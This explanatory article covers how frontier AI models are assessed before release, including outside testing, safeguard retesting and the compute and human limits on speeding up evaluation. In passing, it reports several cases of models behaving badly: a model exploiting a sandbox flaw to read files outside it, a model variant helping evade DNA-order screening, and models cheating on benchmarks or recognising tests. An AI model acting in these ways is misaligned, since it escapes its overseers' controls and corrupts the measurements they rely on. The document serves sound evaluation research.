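# Which parts of frontier AI risk assessment cannot be sped up

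## What is checked before a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a company carries out a risk assessment, which consists of the tests, analysis and judgement it uses to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. Company staff do most of this work, but government institutes and private evaluators often test the model before release too. Some tests are exams that a computer sets and marks, and these finish sooner with more computing power. Others require people to learn a task, attempt it and report back.

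Assessments concentrate on a small number of severe risks. A person might misuse the model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack. Another risk is loss of control, in which the model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it and they cannot reliably stop it. Developers publish their results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three headings for dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to advance AI research. Self-improvement is relevant to loss of control because AI systems that improve quickly are harder for people to oversee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on the model's behavior, such as whether it obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users.

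Companies set many of their release criteria in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by April 2026. Under these policies, if a model's abilities in some area cross a stated threshold, the company commits to adding protections, limiting access to verified users or, at a high enough level, withholding the model from the public. Nearly all the policies set thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

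The word "evaluation" causes confusion because risk managers and AI developers use it differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Evaluation there means comparing a risk with the criteria and judging whether to accept it. AI developers use the word for the tests themselves, which risk managers would count as analysis.

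### Who does the testing

The developer has the fullest access to the model. It runs its own tests, builds the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can add expertise and methods that expose a company's blind spots. Governments and customers also have more reason to trust a safety claim that someone else has examined. But outside testing requires the company to guard against leaks and assign its own staff to support the testers.

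The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

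The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among its responsibilities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

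The centre's independence is now in question. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same story, describes the centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that an executive order has created a classified government assessment of models' cyber abilities, with early government access to the models that qualify.

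Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a research nonprofit, is best known for measuring how well agents (models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) handle long tasks. Apollo Research tests for deception and similar behaviour, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. More than one evaluator may examine the same model. For example, OpenAI included tests by both AISI and Apollo in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

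### One release, step by step

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, and SecureBio later published the dates of its part in the assessment. Most releases go through roughly the same steps, though the steps overlap and a bad result can send the model back to an earlier step.

Pre-release checks start when training ends, or when the developer picks a late checkpoint, a version of the model saved near the end of training. Testers need that model in several forms. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied variants that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. Some had the full protections of the public product. One lacked the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous biological content. A "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards. Testers use the unprotected variants to find out what the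 model can do, and the protected ones to find out how much of that a user could reach.

Automated tests usually run early because they need few people. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored by machine, that testers can use to compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by PhD-level virologists. The GPT-6.2 Astra variant without classifiers scored about 61% on it, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Other automated tests give an agent a whole job. In one of SecureBio's tests, the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone, and the railfree variant sometimes beat the published results. Zhang points out that automated tests are repeatable and broad, but they poorly reproduce how a real person would go back and forth with an AI system while trying to misuse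 it.

A first score can also understate what a model can do. Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, software and further training. The developer knows the model best, so outside testers often want its advice. OpenAI suggested ways to get the highest performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

Red-teaming begins at about the same stage. People or machines try to make the model or its safeguards fail. In expert red-teaming, specialists do this work. SecureBio virologists, for example, questioned the variants by hand to judge how much hazardous knowledge the model had and how readily it would share it. Zhang warns that such findings depend on who takes part and what resources they have.

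The last of the three main methods Zhang lists for assessing misuse risks is the uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likens these trials to randomised controlled trials in medicine. Researchers typically give one group of participants the model and compare them with a control group. In a trial from March 2026, Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave novices biosecurity knowledge tasks. Zhang reports that novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate as those with only an ordinary internet search.

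Of the three methods, the uplift trial comes closest to measuring what company thresholds describe. Several policies define danger by how much a model would help a particular kind of person, such as someone with a basic technical background, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra included knowledge benchmarks, agent tasks, a refusal test and manual questioning by experts, but no uplift trial. Good practice for such trials is also unsettled. CAISSI published a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November, a week after the model's release.

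Uplift trials are less useful for assessing loss of control, because the model could cause harm without a human user. Testers instead give the model simulated work and watch for deception or rule-breaking. Evidence also sometimes turns up unplanned. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that an outside partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

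Meanwhile the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use. Each safeguard needs testing, and retesting after a change, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. Its main concern came from a test of whether an agent would help someone get a dangerous DNA order past the screening that commercial suppliers use. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models, with the classifiers off, had refused every such request, but the new model refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion, and that help could also have applied to a harmful sequence.

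OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, and the new variant refused every request with classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The variants with full protections had refused throughout, so the gap was in a backup layer. SecureBio cares about that layer because an attacker may get around the classifiers, and a company may turn them off for customers it trusts.

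Some safety fixes are much quicker than others. Anthropic addressed some safety issues in its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models largely by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. It left the deeper fix for the training of future models.

What outside evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets evaluators send queries and read the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers the whole system and includes the ability to train it further. Evaluators also need time and information about how the company built and tested the model, but they often get days rather than weeks to do their work.

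After the checks, the evaluators and the developer write up their findings, and someone at the company decides whether to release the model, delay it, or withhold it. Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The decision matters most when a company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

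### Calendar time and effort

Suppose a house buyer has three weeks between first getting inside and having to sign the contract. One inspector can check the roof, wiring and pipes in six hours, and three who split the job could finish in two. Adding people doesn't speed up the radon test. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps up from the ground, and its level changes with the weather and the time of day, so even a short test requires leaving a detector in the house for at least two days. Placing and reading the detector takes only a few minutes. Ten detectors would give ten readings, but still after two days. A one-hour reading would come sooner but would be a poor guide to the air the family will breathe.

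Effort is the total person-hours or computing hours a piece of work uses. The inspection takes six hours of effort whether one person does it or three. Calendar time is the number of days from the start of the work to its end, however many people or machines work on it. The radon test takes far more calendar time than effort. The buyer's three weeks are the review window. For an AI model, the review window is the period between evaluators' first access and the decision that depends on their findings.

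Published accounts of AI testing usually give the calendar time at best. GPT-6.2 Astra was released 22 days after SecureBio first got access, and one week of that period fell between the preliminary findings and the arrival of the updated variants. The dates do not show how much of the 22 days went to computing, expert work or waiting for others to finish. A company that wanted to halve the period would need to know this, because money can easily buy more effort but only sometimes shortens the calendar time.

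If compute and staff were unlimited, the length of a sound assessment would depend on how long its slowest steps take and which of them have to wait for another to finish. An assessment is sound here if each test runs long enough to measure what its designers intended. This standard does not require the tests to prove a model safe. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told the House of Commons in Ottawa in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

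## Why can some assessment work not be hurried?

An assessment takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. Planners find that chain by drawing a precedence graph, a diagram with arrows from each step to the ones that must wait for it. The longest chain, measured in days, is called the critical path. Work on any other step can take a lot of effort without changing the finishing date.

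### The critical path

If the house buyer's two-day radon test finds too much gas, a contractor needs five days to fit an extraction fan, and a second two-day test then has to confirm that the fan works. Meanwhile, a lawyer spends six days on the contract, and an inspector spends one day checking the roof, wiring and pipes. The jobs add up to 16 days, but the buyer can sign after nine, because only the radon jobs have to be done one after another and the other work happens at the same time. Hiring a second lawyer would not make the signing earlier, and the first could start three days late without delaying it. Planners call this spare time "float".

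Now suppose the buyer pays extra for a contractor who fits the fan in one day. The radon jobs then take five days instead of nine, but the lawyer still needs six, so the buyer signs after six days. Saving four days on the fan brings the signing forward by only three, and the buyer can sign any sooner only if the lawyer finishes sooner.

AI assessments contain similar chains of test, fix and retest, as when SecureBio had to wait for OpenAI's updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra.

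The critical path method began in the chemical industry. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a trial on du Pont's plans for a $10 million chemical plant, which included 393 construction jobs and 156 waits for designs and deliveries. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, meaning that a delay to any of them would delay the whole plant. Seven deliveries were also critical, and du Pont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. By concentrating on the critical jobs, the company could have finished two months early at no extra cost, and two months earlier still for 1% more in direct costs. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without this information would probably have rushed every job and quoted a far higher price.

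*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to teams of AI agents, in which a main agent splits a research question among several subagents and waits for their reports. The total work is the sum of all the agents' steps. The critical path is the main agent's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round of delegation. If one subagent needs 30 steps and four others need five each, adding a sixth shortens the critical path only if it takes over part of the 30-step job. Better training cut the critical path by about a quarter compared with a standard method, and the answers became slightly more accurate. However, these figures count steps rather than time, and a step takes longer if it has to wait for a slow website.

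### What more workers can and cannot do

A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the limit on what extra workers can save. Let *s* be the serial time, which nobody can divide, and *p* the time one worker would need for the work that can be divided. With *k* workers in parallel, the total time is

T(k) = s + p/k

An assessment with 40 days of work that must be done in sequence and 60 days that can be divided takes one worker 100 days, two workers 70 and ten workers 46. Doubling the team from ten to twenty saves only three more days. Even with unlimited workers or computers, the assessment would take at least 40 days, so parallel work can make it at most two and a half times as fast.

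The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. Even if engineers cut the housekeeping by half or a little more, it would limit the whole machine to five to seven times its sequential speed. Amdahl concluded that effort spent speeding up parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much. Similarly, if an AI agent has to take 1,000 steps in order during a test, more chips won't shorten the run, but faster chips might.

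Twenty years later, Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had used a machine with 1,024 processors to run three scientific programs more than 1,000 times as fast as a single processor would have. The serial share of these programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, so Amdahl's law should have capped the gain at 250 times or less. The researchers exceeded that limit by making the problems bigger. Gustafson argued that people who get a more powerful computer rarely use it to finish the old calculation sooner, and instead run a more detailed one in the same time.

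Evaluators may well do the same. In the example above, ten workers who kept the full 100 days could spend 60 days on divisible work and complete 600 days' worth of it, ten times as much as one worker. They could test more languages, kinds of attack and variants of the model. That would improve the assessment and be a good reason to buy more compute, but the serial work would still take 40 days.

### Adding people late

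Amdahl's formula overestimates how much large teams can speed up work because it leaves out the time workers take from each other. Frederick Brooks, a software engineer who had managed large projects at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* how people lose this time. Someone who already knows the work has to stop and train newcomers, and people who work on connected parts have to keep each other informed. A team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so three people form three pairs, and ten people form 45.

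Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. Only two people make progress that month, so five people have seven person-months of work to do in the final month. The team also loses some finished work when it divides the job again, and it has to test the result for longer. Brooks concludes that the product arrives as late as it would have with the original three. He states the rule now called Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," as an outrageous oversimplification. It applies to people added late, and a large team that starts together, trained and with separate tasks, can still save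 time.

Brooks found that testing depended more on doing things in order than any other part of a software schedule, and that the time it took depended on how many errors turned up and how subtle they were. Few of the projects he examined had set aside half their schedule for testing, but most ended up spending half on it. Because testing comes last, managers learned of the delay just before the delivery date. A safety assessment before a release also comes last, so its delays also show up just before the planned release date.

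AI agents might weaken Brooks's law, since a new copy of an agent can read the project's documents in minutes, but they still have to coordinate. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave software jobs to teams of between one and 32 agents. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This evidence is only indirect, because it measures computing effort rather than calendar time, and it comes from one older model. Teams of specialist agents led by a coordinator produced work competitive in quality with that of other team designs, but took longer.

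How well a task divides seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits neatly into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of subagents, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents busy at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Newer models may coordinate better, but they still have to wait for a result that the next step needs.

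### Where time floors come from

A step's time floor is the shortest calendar time it can take without changing what it measures. Some floors are hard, meaning that no amount of money or preparation can lower them. The radon test's two days are an example. Other floors are soft and hold only under present arrangements. An evaluator with two virologists and one week has to ask fewer questions than planned, which makes it a different test. With four virologists under contract, the evaluator could ask all the planned questions in that week.

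Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously, but he argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even a very capable AI would be slowed by the pace of the outside world, missing data and laws that protect people. Five sources of delay matter most for AI assessments.

Some assessment work depends on physical and biological processes that cannot be hurried. According to Amodei, many laboratory procedures take days or weeks because cells take time to grow, and animal experiments can take months. This affects AI assessment when testers want to know whether a model helps someone do real laboratory work, not only answer questions about it. More incubators allow more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as before.

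**Human learning.** In an uplift trial, participants may need time to learn a task, make mistakes and try again with the model's help. This learning is part of what the trial measures, so researchers can't shorten it without changing what they measure. If they halve the time, they learn how much the model helps someone in a hurry, but a determined attacker may have longer. Adding participants makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Newly hired evaluators also need time to learn, but their employer can train them before the model arrives.

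**Some steps depend on the last result.** An evaluator trying to draw out a model's full ability has to see how it failed before deciding what to try next. A company repairing a safeguard has to see the attack that got through. These steps often have to happen in order, but each round can be shortened by having staff ready to act on a result the same day and by using faster computers. Sometimes a team can also skip a round by guessing. If a company prepares three possible repairs and has them all tested at once, it may save two rounds, though two of the tests will turn out to be unnecessary. Guessing works only when someone can foresee the likely repairs, and the most important findings are often surprises.

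A shortage of specialists in virology or cyberattacks can delay an assessment, and so can the search for suitable trial participants. Kelley and Walker describe a similar problem in a project that needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, which made the critical path about 20% longer. A company can reduce such delays by paying experts to be on call, or by keeping a list of volunteers who have already passed the necessary checks. It has to do so early, because three weeks is too short to train a virologist. Beyond some point, spending more does not make the work faster. Kelley and Walker gave every job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take however much was spent. One reason for the limit was space, since hiring ten workers would not speed up a job at a site with room for only five.

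**Some effects take time to develop.** Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might come to depend on it over several months. Researchers who observe 1,000 users only on their first day can't learn how those users will behave on the hundredth. Of all the limits on speed, this one is probably the hardest to reduce, because the effect itself depends on time passing.

Many slow steps combine work that can be sped up with work that cannot. For example, an uplift trial might spend three weeks finding participants and two weeks observing them. Good preparation could cut the wait by more than half, but a manager who sees only the five-week total might conclude that the trial is too slow to be worth running.

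Amodei adds that limits which are fixed today may loosen as science improves. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. An AI evaluator could likewise replace human participants with simulated ones and finish in an afternoon. Whether this reduces the minimum time an assessment takes depends on whether simulated participants give the same results as human ones. Checking this requires running the study with humans at least once, and probably again when models change enough that the old comparison may no longer hold. Until then, the quick version is a different test. Brooks makes a similar point about a cook who turns up the heat to finish an omelette on time and serves it partly burned and partly raw.

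### Is ethics approval a hard floor?

Universities and many other research organisations require an ethics committee to approve a study before it enrols human participants. The committee checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants know what they are agreeing to. For an uplift trial, it may also ask what happens to any dangerous knowledge they pick up.

There is a good case for treating this minimum time as fixed. Researchers may not skip the committee's review, more compute does not make the committee meet sooner, and no participant can start until it has decided. Kelley and Walker would have included the wait in their diagram as a job, as they did with waits for deliveries and spending approval.

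But if the committee reviewed the application three weeks sooner with the same care, the participants would do the same tasks and get the same scores. Much of the wait may pass before anyone opens the application. So the wait can be shortened, even though the review is compulsory. Amodei similarly argues that bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay to medical trials, while accepting that legal and ethical limits deserve respect.

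The committee's own thinking is hard to shorten. A committee that takes ten minutes to approve a trial that needed two days of discussion has not done the same job, even if the trial's results are the same. Researchers can hold that discussion earlier by asking the committee to approve a general plan before the model exists, with the tasks, protections and types of participant already settled. The committee would then need to look again only if the finished model posed risks that the plan had not covered. This could easily happen with the most capable new models, and the wait for approval would then hold up the assessment just before release.

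## Which parts of an assessment get faster with more compute?

Extra compute speeds up benchmarks the most, because an agent's attempt at one task does not depend on its attempt at another. Testers can run all the attempts at once on separate machines. MLE-Bench, an OpenAI benchmark, gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full run at 1,800 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Using 75 GPUs instead of one would cut the time from 75 days to one day.

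Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did this on a larger scale, testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of rented machines. They first had to write software to manage the machines, a large engineering project, but an evaluator can finish that kind of work before a new model arrives.

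### How many runs a result needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, since the model might have done better or worse on a different set of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. The table shows the numbers for a model that passes half its tasks, assuming one attempt per task and two hours per run.

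| Margin of error | Runs needed | Time with 10 runs at once | Time with 100 runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| ±5 points | 385 | 78 hours | 8 hours |
| ±2.5 points | 1,537 | 308 hours | 32 hours |

With ten runs at a time, the most precise result would take nearly 13 days, more than half of the 22 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release. No amount of parallel access would bring any of these times below two hours, the length of a single run.

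Extra runs also help testers find rare behaviour. If an agent deletes files without permission in 2% of runs, a tester who does 20 runs has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. The tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Running the same tasks again is less useful than running new ones. A score depends partly on luck in the model's answers and partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Repeats reduce only the first kind of luck. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, even unlimited repeats would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by only two-thirds. With 100 such tasks, the margin of error would fall from about ten percentage points to just under six, and reducing it further would require someone to write more tasks.

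The new tasks also have to differ from the old ones. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large as the one calculated with the simple formula.

METR (2026) narrowed the confidence intervals on its time horizon estimates by adding tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR still calls such intervals very wide.

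Testers can sometimes reduce the amount of testing instead. On simple question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that past agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes another method, which stops a run once its outcome looks predictable. Both methods preserve rankings, but a safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. The hardest tasks might be the first to reveal it, and a filter for medium difficulty removes them.

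### What models can take over from people

In automated red-teaming, one model invents attacks, the model under test responds, and often a third model judges the result. Each conversation has to go turn by turn, but thousands can run at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's automated behavioral audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic has also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though it says the tests still have limits.

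An automated attacker is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the attacks it should have found. A good result covers only the kinds of situation that the designers or their models thought of. The model under test may also notice that the situation is artificial. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warned that models are learning to recognise tests, which leaves evaluators guessing how they would behave in the real world. Running ten times as many scenarios would not solve this if the model recognised all of them as tests.

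Models can also grade work that has no single right answer. PaperBench tests agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria, more than 400 per paper. Hugging Face puts the cost of grading at $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini model and about $830 with the larger o1. A human expert would have to check the same criteria by hand.

Models can also search transcripts, the records of everything an agent did during a run. Some runs process at least 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) on a single task, too many for a person to read. Kapoor and colleagues had models search their transcripts for suspicious behaviour and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one benchmark's official software gave the agent real test examples, so they threw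 those results out. To check the method, they read a sample of the flagged transcripts, which could reveal false alarms but not the cases the models had missed.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for both kinds of error. They built AI scanners for four common flaws, such as leaked answers and broken tools, and compared the scanners' verdicts with human grades on 742 transcripts. They measured sensitivity, the share of real flaws that a scanner flags, and specificity, the share of sound transcripts that it does not flag. Accuracy varied widely. A scanner based on GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of the cases in which a model could pass by guessing, while one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 17% of tool failures. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have increased agreement between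 the two.

The GPT-5.4 scanner detected leaked answers with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a leaked answer. The scanner would flag 70 of those and wrongly flag 144 others. If a person needs 20 minutes per transcript, five people could read the 214 flagged ones in under two working days, compared with more than eight for the whole set. However, two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, and the evaluator would miss the 30 leaks that the scanner didn't flag.

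Evaluators also have to measure a scanner's accuracy before they can rely on it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends comparing the scanner's labels with human ones, and using several people to label subjective qualities such as harmfulness because people often disagree about them. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. They can read an older model's transcripts in advance, but the scanners' accuracy differed so much between benchmarks that the estimate may not hold for a new test.

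### Limits that money or access would remove

Outside evaluators often cannot run as many tests at once as they would like. They told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its rate limit, which caps how much anyone can use the model in a given time. In the example above, a limit of ten runs at once instead of 100 would lengthen an eight-hour test to more than three days. The developer could raise the limit without changing what the test measures, but it would have to set aside computing capacity it could use elsewhere.

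Companies can also loosen other restrictions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. But such arrangements are voluntary, and Chan told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with companies.

Evaluators also told Axios that larger security benchmarks use so much compute that they are becoming too expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that running one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800, while Hugging Face estimates about $9,500 for a single agent on PaperBench. Repeat runs multiply the cost, but they matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than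 $75,000. A company that spends $50 million or more on training a model can easily afford this, but a small nonprofit may not be able to, so the limit is mostly funding.

Faster access to the model shortens only part of each run, because an agent also spends time waiting for websites, software and, in some tests, simulated users. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) attributes about 34% of the running time on WebArena, a web-browsing test, to this kind of interaction, and about 41% on TAU2-Bench, a customer-service test. Even if the model answered instantly, a WebArena run would still take about a third as long. Evaluators could shorten the remaining time with faster test software, unless the delay is part of what they want to test.

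### Limits that would remain

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks more likely to be. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

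In safety testing, a benchmark is most useful when a low score helps rule out a risk. If a model fails at the basic steps of a cyberattack, evaluators have good reason to think it cannot carry out the whole attack. Once the benchmark is saturated, meaning the model passes nearly every task, evaluators can no longer rule out the risk this way, and more runs would only measure the high score more precisely.

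METR (2026) ran into this problem when it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make. It said that a limit based on testing alone would require more hard tasks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

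Harder tasks can be difficult to obtain at any price. A customer asked EquiStamp, a private evaluator, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

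Suspicious results need human judgement as well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate as about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. More runs might have narrowed the uncertainty around each estimate, but METR would still have had to decide how to count the cheating attempts.

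Even careful reading sometimes doesn't settle whether a model cheated. In one of the cybersecurity transcripts that Mohl and colleagues examined, a model broke into a program using a secret key that it seemed to remember from its training. Neither the scanners nor the human grader could confidently classify this as cheating or as fair use of public knowledge. An evaluator can hire more people to read transcripts, but those people need to know the benchmark well and discuss the ambiguous cases together. With enough machines and a high enough rate limit, many benchmark runs would take a day or less. The evaluator would then mostly be waiting for people to read the transcripts or to write tasks that the model could still fail.

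## How long does a human uplift trial take?

An uplift trial takes longer than a benchmark because people have to learn the work and then do it. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory to find out whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial lasted from 26 June to 22 August 2025, but the project occupied a team of four for more than a year.

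For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could choose among the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

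The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The success rates for single tasks, as Active Site reports them, looked better for AI:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
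| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant, though the difference for cell culture came close. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but this comparison is weaker because people who stay to the end may differ from those who drop out.

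After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

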